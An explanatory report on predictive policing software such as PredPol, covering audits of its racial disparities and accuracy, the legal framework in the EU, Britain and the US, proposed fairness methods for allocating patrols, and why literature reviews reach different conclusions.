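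Some boxes also had few or no residents. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered the car parks of shops and sports fields in wealthier White areas, and the analysis counted them as targeting the people living nearby. This made White residents look more heavily targeted than they were.

In Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol's software forecast an assault at one public housing complex, the Sweet Union Apartments, 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the department received duplicate forecasts because it had set up too many shifts. Duplicates would inflate the total, but they would not explain why at least 83 percent of the town's Black residents lived in the areas with the most forecasts, compared with about 23 percent of its White residents.

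### The company's reply

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, answered that some areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. He also called the data erroneous, partly because it included test forecasts for departments that had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed forecasts from outside the periods when departments confirmed they had used it.

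The company's reply about reported crime may be correct, and the analysis cannot refute it because The Markup compared the boxes with residents, not with crimes. As in the earlier example of areas A and B, the same boxes can be unequal relative to residents and equal relative to crimes. To test the company's explanation, the reporters would have needed each department's crime records for the same areas. Even those records would not have shown whether an area had more boxes than its true amount of crime warranted, because reporting rates can differ between neighbourhoods.

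The reply also does not apply to every department. Residents rarely report drug possession, yet the files contained nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald said the company advised customers against forecasting such offences, but they made their own decisions. The feedback that Lum and Isaac simulated with Oakland's drug records was therefore possible in at least one real deployment.

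In all 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrests per resident were higher in the areas the software targeted most, but they could have been higher there before the departments began using it. The reporters could not attribute any arrest to a forecast because nearly every department refused to release records showing whether officers had gone to the targeted areas.

### How long officers stayed

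The best public figures on patrol visits come from Los Angeles, where the civilian Police Commission asked its inspector general to examine the programme. By then the whole department could use PredPol, which forecast only car theft and theft from vehicles.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that two systems for recording time in the boxes gave incompatible results. One system relied on officers to enter one code when they arrived and another when they left. The other system used the patrol car's location.

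| Area | Hours in boxes, from officers' codes | Hours in boxes, from car locations |
|---|---|---|
| Devonshire | 3,877 | 901 |
| Harbor | 9 | 373 |

Officers who forgot to log out would have inflated the first figure, and those who never logged in would have lowered it. In the automatic system's records, two of the boxes with the most patrol time contained police buildings, so parked cars may have counted as patrols. The system also recorded five visits of more than ten hours by officers who had been working elsewhere. The inspector general gave up trying to relate patrol time to crime in each area.

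The inspector general also examined 24,247 automatically recorded visits from January 2019. About 74 percent lasted less than a minute and 56 percent lasted 30 seconds or less, which suggests that officers were mostly driving past. The visits totaled about two hours a day for each of the 21 divisions, whereas officers in the 2011–13 trial reported more than ten (31 minutes in each of twenty boxes).

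Measurement error may explain part of that difference, since officers in the trial also logged their own arrivals and departures. If they often forgot to log out, the 31-minute figure is too high, and so are the earlier estimates of patrol hours per crime prevented. But if the difference is real, the trial is a poor guide to what the department did a few years later.

The inspector general concluded that the effect on residents was probably limited, because most visits were short and the busiest boxes were in business areas. This is reasonable for the typical box but less convincing for the 196 boxes, one in seven, that had 30 or more visits in the month. The data also did not link boxes to stops or searches. Short visits make a large reduction in crime less plausible too, yet the inspector general repeated the unsupported claim that the model's patrols had reduced crime twice as much as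 the analysts' patrols.

### The accuracy test in Plainfield

Patrols can make a correct forecast look wrong by preventing the crime. Plainfield, New Jersey, avoided this problem because its police department paid for PredPol but, according to its officials, almost never used it to direct patrols. The records show a patrol in only 129 of 23,760 prediction boxes.

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excluded those 129 boxes and compared the rest with crime reports from February to December 2018. A forecast counted as correct if police recorded a crime of the predicted type inside the box during the shift, which lasted almost twelve hours. To allow for imprecise addresses, The Markup enlarged each box from 500 to 600 feet across, which increased its area by 44 percent.

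Fewer than 0.5% of the forecasts were correct. Of the 336 recorded crimes of the types the software forecast, 34 happened where and when it had predicted. The Markup described this as slightly better than picking locations at random.

That comparison can be checked roughly. Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for some 470 of the enlarged boxes, and the test covered 594 twelve-hour periods. Dividing the recorded crimes among all these combinations gives the success rate of a box placed at random:

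| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct | Random box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.56% | 0.05% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.08% | 0.04% |

The burglary forecasts were about twice as good as chance, which fits the description. The robbery and assault forecasts were about eleven times as good, or seven times if each crime counts only once. (Some crimes matched several overlapping forecasts.)

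The percentages are low partly because the software produced so many boxes. Police recorded only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults, so even a perfect forecaster who had to mark 5,722 separate boxes would have been right at most 2.4 percent of the time. The model in the Los Angeles trial had a similarly low success rate but still outperformed the analysts.

The hit rate also depends on the size of the box and the length of the forecast. If a box has a 0.56 percent chance of a robbery or assault in one shift, it has about a 7.5 percent chance over a week of fourteen shifts. Doubling the length of its sides would raise the rate up to fourfold if the surrounding streets were equally risky. Counting any type of crime raised Plainfield's rate to 18 percent. A company can therefore make its product look much more accurate by marking larger areas for longer, without giving officers more useful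 information.

The Markup did not compare the software with a simple map of past crimes, which would have been a better test. It cites a study of Seattle in which 4.5 percent of blocks had half of the recorded crime over 14 years, or about eleven times the average per block. The Seattle researchers identified the blocks in hindsight and counted all types of crime, but the figure suggests that a fixed list of high-crime blocks might have done as well as PredPol did for robbery and assault.

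Many police officers reached a similar conclusion. When The Markup contacted the 38 departments for its first investigation, 13 replied, and 11 had stopped using the software. A spokesman in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said his department did not need to pay a company to learn that a local shopping centre had a shoplifting problem.

### Why Los Angeles and other cities stopped

The LAPD announced changes to its programme in October 2019. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that many departments had by then dropped PredPol because it did not reduce crime and mostly gave officers information they already had.

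In April 2020 the LAPD stopped using the PredPol software. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, Chief Michel Moore attributed the decision to the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, credited public pressure.

The budget explanation is incomplete, because the inspector general had found a year earlier that the department was getting the software for free. The company may have been about to start charging again, which would fit the memo's reference to new contracts. But the department would probably have tried harder to keep the software if it had been convinced of its value, and it could not show from its own records that the software worked.

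In June 2020, the city council of Santa Cruz, where officers had first tested the software, banned predictive policing unless the council approves a system after considering the evidence on accuracy and bias. Unlike the LAPD's decision, the ban prevents a future police chief from buying another product without the council's approval.

### What replaced PredPol

As Geolitica, formerly PredPol, prepared to close at the end of 2023, SoundThinking hired its engineers, acquired some of its intellectual property and began moving its customers to a similar product. A SoundThinking executive told The Markup that the company had not bought the code of Geolitica's forecasting model. The records from Plainfield and Los Angeles are therefore not direct evidence about SoundThinking's product.

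That product, ResourceRouter, grew out of HunchLab, the software in the Philadelphia trial. SoundThinking bought HunchLab in 2018, according to the digital rights group EFF. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how ResourceRouter directs officers to a location within their beat, where a timer shows how long to stay, often 15 minutes. The timer could prevent both the drive-past visits common in Los Angeles and very long stays, but it does not limit how often the same block appears on the list.

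Place forecasting seems to be a small part of SoundThinking's business. In the same report, the chief executive's letter sets 2026 sales targets for gunshot detection, number-plate readers, weapons detection and a police search engine, but none for ResourceRouter. The company had about 319 customers across all its products at the end of 2025. The United States has no national register of police software, so nobody can say reliably how many American forces still forecast places.

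British forces also continue to map and forecast crime hot spots, as in the West Midlands knife crime model. In August 2025 the British government announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales by 2030. The map would use artificial intelligence to combine records from police, councils and social services, including information on the behaviour of known offenders. That would make it harder to separate forecasts about places from forecasts about people, a distinction that is important in European Union law.

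### What the law covers

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list place-based crime prediction as outside the ban's scope.

According to the law firm Freshfields, a system can still fall under the ban if it uses location data to profile a person. A map that ranks blocks by past burglaries would be legal under this rule, but software that rated a man as a likely burglar solely from a profile based on his address could be illegal. If an officer becomes suspicious of that man because he is standing in a box marked on the map, the ban does not apply, since the officer, not the software, has assessed him.

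The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices*. Courts could therefore interpret the ban differently. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after it took effect, however, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action.

The AI Act also allows "high-risk" systems but requires safeguards such as human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that crime prediction systems outside the ban are high-risk, but the entry it cites concerns systems that assess people. A forecast that uses only the time, place and type of past crimes probably falls outside both the ban and the high-risk rules, even if it sends most patrols to one ethnic group's neighbourhoods.

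The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but the Equality Act 2010 requires police forces and other public authorities to consider how their policies affect different racial groups. This duty covers crime maps as well as risk scores for individuals. A force must examine the likely effects but does not have to achieve equal patrols.

American federal law offers less protection against unintended disparities than it did when The Markup published its first investigation. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, as most police departments do. For decades the Justice Department's Title VI regulations also prohibited practices with an unjustified disparate impact, meaning those that harmed one racial group more than others, even unintentionally. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could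 not sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the government. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions.

A resident who challenges a patrol map under Title VI must prove intentional discrimination. That is difficult when the software uses no data on race and the department can say it chose the boxes based on burglary reports. The Markup's comparison of neighbourhoods measures disparate impact, so it could support a complaint under a state law that still recognises disparate-impact claims, but it would rarely be enough on its own to prove intent.

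## Changing the model or the allocation to reduce disparity

The law leaves most decisions about unequal patrols to police departments and the companies that sell them software. They can change the model, the rule that uses its scores to select map boxes, or what they send to those boxes. PredPol's founders proposed the best-known change to the model, but the company never adopted it.

### A penalty for unequal patrols

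The Los Angeles formula estimated a separate background rate for each cell. In their 2018 paper on fairness, Mohler and colleagues kept the triggering part of that formula but calculated the background rate of cell g from a few facts about it:

μ_g = exp(a · z_g)

The list z_g contains the average number of past crimes and the White, Black and Hispanic populations of the surrounding census area. The list a contains a coefficient for each. If the coefficient for Black residents is −0.002, for example, 500 Black residents multiply the background rate by exp(−1), or about 0.37. The model can therefore raise or lower the scores of whole neighbourhoods according to who lives there.

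Without a fairness correction, the program chooses a, θ and ω to maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the recorded crimes:

L = Σ log λ(t_i) − Σ ∫ λ_g(t) dt

The first sum uses the score of each crime's cell at the moment of the crime, so it is larger when the model gives high scores to the cells where crimes happen. The second is the total number of crimes the model predicts over the whole period. Subtracting it stops the program from improving the fit by raising every score.

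The correction uses patrol per resident as its measure of fairness. For each racial group m, p_m is the average share of the group's members who live inside the day's boxes. F adds up the squared differences between all pairs of groups, and the program maximises L − χF instead of L:

F = Σ (p_m − p_m′)²

The weight χ determines how much accuracy the program gives up for more equal patrols. If the boxes contain 0.5 percent of White residents, 1 percent of Black residents and 1.5 percent of Hispanic residents, F is 0.00015. The researchers set χ at 10⁸, so the penalty is 15,000 points of log-likelihood. If the shares change to 0.8, 1 and 1 percent, the penalty falls to 800. Because most of the penalty disappears before the groups are equal, a gap can remain if closing it would worsen the fit by more than the penalty that is left.

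F also changes in jumps, because a small change in a coefficient either alters which cells are in the top fifty or has no effect. Methods that follow a smooth slope to the maximum don't work here, so the researchers used a search that compares several sets of coefficients and moves towards the better ones. This search can stop at a local maximum, so an equally fair but more accurate model may exist.

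### The Indianapolis results

Mohler and colleagues fitted both versions to Indianapolis crime records from 2012 and tested them on 2013. Each day they marked the fifty highest-scoring 300-by-300-metre cells separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft.

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol per Black resident, compared with White | 1.5 to 2.5 times | About equal for robbery and car theft, 20 to 35% higher for assault and burglary |
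| Patrol per Hispanic resident, compared with White | 2 to 4 times | Same as above |
| Predictive accuracy index (PAI) | 30 to 250% higher than with the penalty | 6 to over 15 |

Both versions marked the same area, so the PAI figures mean the penalised model captured 23 to 71 percent fewer crimes, depending on the offence. Its boxes moved towards the city centre and towards mainly White areas in the north and south.

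Mohler and colleagues suggest that the penalised model may still be more accurate than human analysts, whose PAI was below 3 in the earlier trial. That comparison doesn't work, because the PAI depends on the size of the study area, and the Maidstone analyst's PAI was about 59. Someone would have to test both the penalised model and an analyst in Indianapolis to know which is more accurate there.

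The researchers also report only two settings, no penalty and a very large one. A smaller penalty might have removed much of the disparity with less of a tradeoff, but we can't tell from their results. The figures also don't describe PredPol's product exactly, since both versions used racial data and larger cells.

Counting residents also misses people who are stopped away from home. If every box on the map were on a car park where nobody lives, the penalty would be zero, whoever the officers stopped there. The move towards the city centre may have reduced the measured gap partly in this way, if many of the people on those streets live elsewhere.

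A department that adopted the model would have to give up PredPol's promise to use no data on race. A resident whose neighbourhood lost patrols could also cite the racial coefficients as evidence of intentional discrimination, which is otherwise hard to prove. The penalty changes only the scores and does not correct the crime records or change how officers treat people in a box.

### When equal patrols help

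Mohler and colleagues warn that equal patrols may sometimes be less fair. If minority neighbourhoods have high crime figures because of biased arrests, part of the ordinary model's accuracy only reflects that bias, and the penalty can help remove it. If people there really are victims of crime more often, the penalty takes officers away from them, and crime may rise further. The paper leaves open how a department should decide which situation it is in.

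PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the method because it would reduce protection for vulnerable neighbourhoods, where people are most often victims of crime. PredPol also did not send the study to its customers, saying it was independent academic work. Two of the study's five authors sat on PredPol's board.

His argument assumes that patrols mainly protect people. This can be false even where the crime figures are correct, because officers may do more harm than the crimes they prevent. Suppose a city patrols 5 boxes in area A and 15 in area B, then switches to 10 in each. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, patrols of 36 hot spots prevented 24 violent crimes in a year, or two for every three hot spots. At that rate, patrols in the five boxes that B loses would have prevented about three violent crimes a year. If officers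 stop eight people a month in each box, those patrols would also have made 480 stops a year.

If most of those stops are brief and polite, B's residents lose protection and gain little. If many are searches without good reason, residents may well be better off without the five boxes. Equalising patrols therefore helps the more heavily patrolled group only if the extra patrols were mainly a burden. But if patrols in the five boxes were not protecting B, the five boxes added in A will burden the people there.

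Using national data, Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* that each additional officer prevents 0.06 to 0.1 homicides a year, and that the benefit per person is twice as large for Black people as for White people. In cities with large Black populations, however, the benefit for Black residents was smaller and may have been zero, while larger forces still made more arrests for minor offences, particularly of Black people. The study compares the sizes of whole forces, not how they allocate patrols, but it is a good reason not to assume that the national average applies in a particular city.

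Some of the inequality is also between jurisdictions, and no patrol allocation can correct it, even with a fairness penalty, because allocation only divides the officers a city already has. Thacher (2011), in *Distribution of Police Protection*, found that poor and heavily non-white jurisdictions employ far fewer officers per crime than wealthy and White ones.

Residents' judgment is a better guide than a statistical model to whether patrols protect them. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* argues that the benefits and burdens of policing must be fairly distributed, and that consent matters in deciding what is fair. On this view, a department should tell the affected communities about its strategy and seek their support before sending patrols.

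### Choosing boxes under a racial limit

A department can keep the same forecast and change only how it chooses which boxes to patrol. In his 2018 summary, Wheeler proposes choosing the places with the most predicted crime, subject to a limit on the expected share of police stops that involve minorities. In his example, one hot spot has 30 predicted crimes and 90 percent of stops there are of minorities, while another has 28 predicted crimes and 50 percent of stops are of minorities. Patrolling the second may be worthwhile, because it covers only two fewer predicted crimes and the minority share of stops is 40 percentage points lower.

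A computer can solve the problem for a whole city with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best choice under fixed limits. Suppose a department can patrol two of these four cells and makes equally many stops in each:

| Cell | Predicted crimes | Minority share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 95% |
| B | 28 | 90% |
| C | 26 | 60% |
| D | 12 | 50% |

With no limit, the best choice is A and B, with 58 crimes and a minority share of 92.5 percent. With a limit of 80 percent, the best choice is A and C, with 56 crimes. With a limit of 70 percent, it is B and D, with only 40. The count falls by 2 at the first limit and by another 16 at the second, because no high-crime cells with a lower minority share remain.

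In New York, tightening the limit on the minority share of stops quickly reduces the amount of crime in the cells chosen for patrol. Wheeler reports that about 90 percent of police stops there were of minorities, who made up about 70 percent of residents. In nearly all of the twenty cells with the most violent crime, the minority share of stops was above 95 percent. Under a limit of 80 percent, the chosen cells had only about 55 percent as much crime as the original twenty. Matching the minority share of the population would reduce that figure further, so Wheeler thinks the most a department can realistically promise is that its patrols will not worsen the existing disparity. That promise is weak if the existing disparity results from unfair stops.

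The full version appeared as *Allocating Police Resources While Limiting Racial Inequality* (2020). In *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, Wheeler expects his limit and Mohler's penalty to give similar results, but he prefers the limit because it doesn't require experimenting with the size of χ. A city council can also debate a limit of 80 percent much more easily than a weight of 10⁸.

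*FiSH* (Deepak P, 2021) gives decision-makers several sets of hot spots to choose from, ranging from the most noteworthy to the most equal in the population they cover. Its search has to take shortcuts because there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to choose twenty cells from the 1,500 in a division like Southwest Los Angeles.

All these methods change how scores are turned into patrols, but they don't correct errors in the crime records. A limit on shares also doesn't change how officers decide whom to stop. Police could meet the limit by stopping more White people without stopping fewer Black people.

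### Weighting crimes by harm

A department can also count serious crimes more heavily. To value the crimes that patrols prevented, the Pittsburgh researchers used estimates of what each offence costs society:

| Offence | Cost in 2018 dollars | Equivalent number of burglaries |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 10,548,448 | 1,390 |
| Rape | 282,738 | 37 |
| Aggravated assault | 125,671 | 17 |
| Robbery | 49,684 | 6.5 |
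| Car theft | 12,649 | 1.7 |
| Burglary | 7,588 | 1 |
| Other theft | 4,148 | 0.5 |

If a department used these costs as weights, one homicide could keep a cell at the top of the list for as long as the homicide stayed in the data, even if no other crime was recorded there. The weights are also open to dispute. The harm-weighted trial in Indianapolis valued a rape at $41,247, about a seventh of the figure above.

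Harm weighting changes how crime records are converted into scores. Its main advantage for fairness is that minor offences, which officers often discover themselves, hardly affect the map. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* recommends forecasting serious violence partly for this reason. It cites figures from 2001 to 2010 showing that police arrested Black Americans for marijuana possession 3.73 times as often as White Americans, although both groups used the drug at about the same rate.

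But harm weighting may increase the racial gap in patrols. In Baltimore, White neighbourhoods had a much larger share of all crimes than of aggravated assaults, so counting an assault as seventeen burglaries would probably move officers towards Black neighbourhoods. That could be justified if the patrols prevent assaults, but it is the opposite of what the fairness penalty does. The weights also magnify differences in reporting. If victims in one area report two rapes and victims in another report one, the difference counts as 37 burglaries, even if four rapes occurred in each area.

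### Limits on repeated patrols

The weekly swaps in the Pittsburgh trial limited repeated patrols. No cell received the extra patrols two weeks in a row, and no temporary hot spot received them for more than 15 percent of the year.

Without a limit, an accurate method can mark the same blocks indefinitely. When the researchers tested a moving average on three years of past data, marking 1 percent of the city each week, about 70 percent of the selections were cells that it chose every single week. They measured the spread of patrols by entropy:

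H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is cell i's share of all selections. The quantity 2^H is the number of cells that would give the same entropy if they shared the selections equally. It was about 83 for the moving average (H = 6.38) and 1,480 for the method that found temporary hot spots (H = 10.53). A map that used both methods equally captured about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's violent crime than the moving average alone.

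Limiting how long a block is patrolled shortens the burden on it but also interrupts the protection. According to research cited in the trial's paper, deterrence usually lasts only an hour or two after officers leave, so a block patrolled every other week gets roughly half the benefit of one patrolled every week.

Rotation may also leave the disparity between neighbourhoods unchanged. If the forty highest-scoring cells are all in one neighbourhood, rotating twenty boxes among them halves the patrols on each block, but the neighbourhood still has all twenty. Wheeler describes a rule that would prevent this by forbidding hot spots within a mile of each other.

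The Pittsburgh researchers also recommend choosing at random among chronic hot spots with similar scores. The two cells with scores of 0.0401 and 0.0399 would then have an equal chance of being chosen. Random selection would not help a neighbourhood whose scores are all too low because its residents seldom call the police.

### Random patrols that gather data

Police could send some patrols to cells chosen at random, regardless of their scores. This changes how scores determine patrols in order to improve the records that patrols produce. The filter that Ensign and colleagues designed for discovered incidents depends on such patrols.

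Random patrols would produce little data. If Southwest Los Angeles assigned two of its twenty boxes per shift to random cells, each of the roughly 1,500 cells would get about one such box a year. If officers made a discovery in one box out of ten, they would make about 146 discoveries a year across the division, or about 15 in each of ten neighbourhoods, with a margin of error of around 50 percent for each neighbourhood. The department could detect a large difference between neighbourhoods but not rank individual cells.

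Random patrols are most useful for collecting data on offences such as drug possession. They reveal little about unreported burglaries, because an officer driving past a house can't usually tell that someone broke in last week. They also don't change how officers decide whom to search, so any bias in those decisions will carry over into the new data. Some people in low-crime areas would also be stopped for little benefit to their safety, so a department should at least instruct officers not to lower their standards for a search just to collect data.

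### What has been tested in the field

Harm weighting has been tested in the field in Indianapolis, and a wider spread of patrols in Pittsburgh, but methods that explicitly equalise patrols have had no field trial. In their 2026 survey of earlier work, Semsar and colleagues list field studies of predictive policing in Los Angeles, Kent and Memphis, but none of a method designed to make patrols fairer.

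Two newer proposals are still at an early stage. PropFair, which Mashiat and colleagues outlined in 2023, uses a causal model to allocate officers. With ten officers and two areas whose crime rates are 0.3 and 0.7, it sends about 4.5 officers to the first area and about 5.5 to the second, whereas dividing them in proportion to crime would send 3 and 7. The other method trains a program by trial and error to direct patrols, rewarding it for covering the city evenly. Even coverage is a questionable aim if some areas have far more victims than others.

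*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) addresses the data instead. It develops a way to fit a point process when some crimes are missing, and applies it to Bogotá, where reporting rates are unequal. The method could be combined with any of the rules for choosing boxes, but it would still need outside information about how much crime is missing.

### Sending something other than a patrol

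The same map can do much less harm if officers behave differently when they arrive. Goel, Rao and Shroff, in *Precinct or prejudice?*, studied police stops in New York and found that officers stopped people on weaker grounds in high-crime, mainly minority areas, especially public housing. They also stopped minorities on weaker grounds than they did White people in similar situations. If officers had made only the 6 percent of stops most likely to find a weapon, they would still have found most of the weapons, and the racial disparity would have been smaller. Officers could come close to this result with a few simple rules. The analysis uses past stops, so it can't show whether more people would have carried weapons if police had made fewer stops.

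Hot spots policing can also involve more than extra patrols. *Does Hot Spots Policing Inevitably Lead to Unfair and Abusive Police Practices* contrasts an experiment in Minneapolis, which only increased the time officers spent at hot spots, with one in Jersey City, which used a three-step programme against drug markets. The Pittsburgh paper cites a review in which community policing and problem solving reduced crime more than strict enforcement did. A department may therefore be able to make fewer arrests without accepting more crime.

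The city could address some problems without sending officers. If a car park keeps appearing on the map because thieves break into cars there, the city could repair the lights or redesign the entrance. It could pay for better locks on a block with repeated burglaries. These measures suit the Los Angeles model because its boxes mostly stayed in place for weeks, which suggests lasting problems. The Pittsburgh patrols cost about $8,000 per hot spot per year, so a one-off repair at that price would pay for itself within a year if it prevented as much crime.

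There is less evidence for replacing patrols with city services such as repairs than there is for patrols. *Race, Crime, and Police Interaction* calls for more research on how police can work with other city services. A reasonable next step would be to randomly assign forecast hot spots to patrols, repairs or neither, and to count stops and arrests as well as crimes.

Repair crews don't search people or record drug offences, so sending them instead of patrols would remove both the main burden of being in a predicted box and the feedback from officers' discoveries. It would not correct the crime records, so neighbourhoods that report few of their crimes would get too few repairs. Their residents would have the most reason to complain, because a repaired street light is almost entirely a benefit.

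## What reviews of the literature conclude, and why they differ

Researchers have written hundreds of papers on predictive policing, but few tested it in the field. Most tested a model on old crime records or argued about what might go wrong. Reviewers agree that the field evidence is thin, but their conclusions about harm seem to conflict. One review found no empirical evidence for any of the claimed drawbacks, while another warns that skewed data can send too many patrols to poor and minority neighbourhoods.

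The reviews differ in method and scope. *Proactive Policing* (2018), by an American expert committee of the National Academies, assessed every kind of policing that aims to prevent crime and gave most weight to randomised trials and natural experiments. A 2019 review compared the claimed benefits and drawbacks of predictive policing with the evidence for each. *A review of predictive policing from the perspective of fairness* (Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues, 2022) grouped the literature by theme and did not describe a search procedure. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024) searched systematically for evidence that place-based systems work. *Conditions of benefits and risks when algorithmic technology is implemented* (2026) covered both predictive policing and fraud detection.

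| Review | Search | Studies | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Expert committee | No single count | Too few rigorous studies to judge forecasting software; large racial disparities likely when police target high-risk places |
| 2019 review | Four search engines, up to April 2017 | 37 | Mixed evidence of benefits, none of drawbacks |
| Alikhademi and colleagues | By theme | No count | Few evaluations exist, and definitions of fairness conflict |
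| Lee and colleagues | Six databases, 2007 to September 2022 | 161 | Nobody can yet say that it is effective |
| *Conditions of benefits and risks* | Systematic, several disciplines | 157 | Social scientists focus on risks, engineers on benefits |

### What counted as predictive policing

The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) summarizes a 2024 workshop on predictive policing. It reports that David Weisburd, the criminologist who chaired the workshop's planning, said that the term has no precise definition and that people often avoid it, even for systems that seem to fit.

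This makes relevant work hard to find. Lee and colleagues found only 69 of their 161 studies in their main keyword search and another 90 by following citations to and from those studies. The 2019 review kept only publications with "predictive policing" in the title, abstract, summary or keywords. Its references do not include Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland, which came out the year before the search ended.

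Some reviewers also group forecasts about places with scores for individuals. One of the four evaluations in the 2019 review concerned Chicago's list of people at risk of involvement in gun violence. The review's discussion of drawbacks includes a hypothetical former prisoner whom police attention drives back into crime. That objection is plausible for a list of names, but a map of burglaries doesn't identify former prisoners. The 2026 review also covers fraud detection, which makes its general conclusions even harder to apply to patrols.

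Lee and colleagues reviewed only place-based prediction and excluded every model that used only police crime data, because they reasoned that the main threat to privacy comes from combining data from several sources. This rule removed more than 200 papers. It also excludes the Los Angeles trial, the only randomised comparison of PredPol's algorithm with human analysts. Their conclusion therefore does not cover PredPol, although a reader who saw only the title could easily think it does.

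The definition each review chose strongly affected which field studies it considered. For place-based systems, the 2019 review relied on studies from Los Angeles, Shreveport and New York, while Lee and colleagues relied on studies from Shreveport and five other places. The two reviews had one field study in common.

The New York study also gave weaker evidence about patrols than the trials did. It found that the police department's new system predicted crime more accurately than traditional hot spot methods over 24 weeks. The city's crime index had fallen by 6 percent since the system began, but the researchers acknowledged that they could not attribute the whole fall to it. The system also included cameras, number-plate readers and gunshot sensors, so even proof that it reduced crime would not have shown that the forecasts did.

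### Six field studies out of 161

Of the 161 studies that Lee and colleagues found, 155 used only past data. Of these, 134 proposed a forecasting model and tested it on old records, and 130 of those reported favourable results. The reviewers attribute this partly to publication bias, since researchers are more likely to submit a model that works and journals are more likely to accept it. The four exceptions included models that gained little or nothing from adding weather data, hotel reviews or street images.

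The other six studies took place in the field, but three of them chose places in much the same way as ordinary hot spots policing:

- In Lowell, Massachusetts, researchers ranked places by emergency calls and adjusted the boundaries using officers' local knowledge. They then randomly chose half of 34 hot spots for a programme in which officers analysed and tackled each place's problems. Calls about crime and disorder fell by 19.8 percent.
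- In Nashville, police made visible traffic stops where crashes, crimes and drunk driving had been common. Fatal crashes fell by 15.9 percent and injury crashes by 30.8 percent, but the review found no information on a control group.
- In Cardiff, hospitals shared anonymous data on violent injuries, which helped the authorities decide where to send police and use cameras. Serious injuries fell compared with other British cities, while less serious ones increased.

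The remaining three are the trials in Indianapolis, Philadelphia and Shreveport. Only the Shreveport trial compared a forecast with ordinary crime maps, and it found no significant difference. It is therefore the only field study among the 161 that can help a department judge whether software beats its existing maps.

Lee and colleagues write that five of the six field studies showed some effectiveness. That count is generous because they describe the results from Philadelphia and Indianapolis as significant, although neither reduction was clearly different from zero.

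Later reports also make the evidence sound stronger than it does in the review. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the National Academies' full proceedings of the 2024 workshop, states in its summary of Lee's talk that predictive models "can effectively reduce crime", but also reports his view that the evidence is not yet strong enough to offset the concerns. It also describes all six field studies as randomised. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) repeats this and adds that all six accounted for displacement (crime moving elsewhere). According to the review, only three studies tested for displacement, and the Nashville study had no control group.

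Counting "effective" programmes also mixes different comparisons. The Lowell study compared hot spots that received a problem-solving programme with hot spots that did not, while the Shreveport study compared two ways of choosing hot spots. At the workshop, Jerry Ratcliffe argued that critics should compare predictive policing with what police already do: "The comparison point is not no policing". He pointed out that sergeants have always sent extra officers to places they thought were prone to crime, with their own biases and little transparency.

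That comparison can help a police chief choose between a program and a sergeant, but it doesn't show residents how the patrols affect their neighbourhood. Alikhademi and colleagues separate these two questions when they describe the Los Angeles study of arrests. They accept the study as some evidence that PredPol did not worsen existing bias, but note that it does not show that PredPol improved on the analysts' maps.

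### How much of the evidence on bias comes from the field

The reviews rarely sort studies of bias by method, but readers can make a rough count from the citations. Alikhademi and colleagues cite fourteen works on biased data. One is the Oakland simulation, and another is a study of 13 jurisdictions that had used predictive policing, some of which had records of police misconduct. The other twelve are mostly legal analysis, ethical argument and guidance, and one is about recommender systems.

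In their survey of fairness research, Semsar and colleagues describe eight studies of place-based forecasting. Seven used mathematics, simulations or past records, and only the Los Angeles study of arrests measured what happened when officers followed a forecast.

The table below combines these lists with a study of Delhi that Alikhademi and colleagues discuss, three later simulations, The Markup's audit, and two further field studies of arrests, one in Indianapolis and one in the unnamed jurisdiction that Jabri studied. The table is not exhaustive.

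| Kind of work | Number | Co-written by a PredPol founder |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, ethical and technical commentary | 12 | 0 |
| Simulations and tests on past records | 10 | 2 |
| Studies of police practices and record-keeping | 2 | 0 |
| Audits of where a deployed system placed its boxes | 1 | 0 |
| Field measurements of arrests by race | 3 | 2 |

Only three of these 28 works measured arrests by race in the field. Two were randomised trials, each with a PredPol founder among its authors. The third, Jabri's, had no PredPol founder as an author but was not a randomised trial. Nobody has yet published a randomised trial of point-process patrols that reports arrests by race and is independent of PredPol's founders.

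In their Delhi study, Marda and Narayan did not measure arrests but interviewed and observed police staff who worked with the city's crime-mapping system. As Alikhademi and colleagues recount, some callers from temporary settlements had no address to give, and some housewives who rarely left their immediate area did not know theirs. The type of crime entered on the map depended on how the officer or call taker understood the caller, and wealthier people were under-represented in the data. A crime can therefore be reported to the police and still be missing from the map or appear in the wrong place. The study did not measure how much these errors changed patrols.

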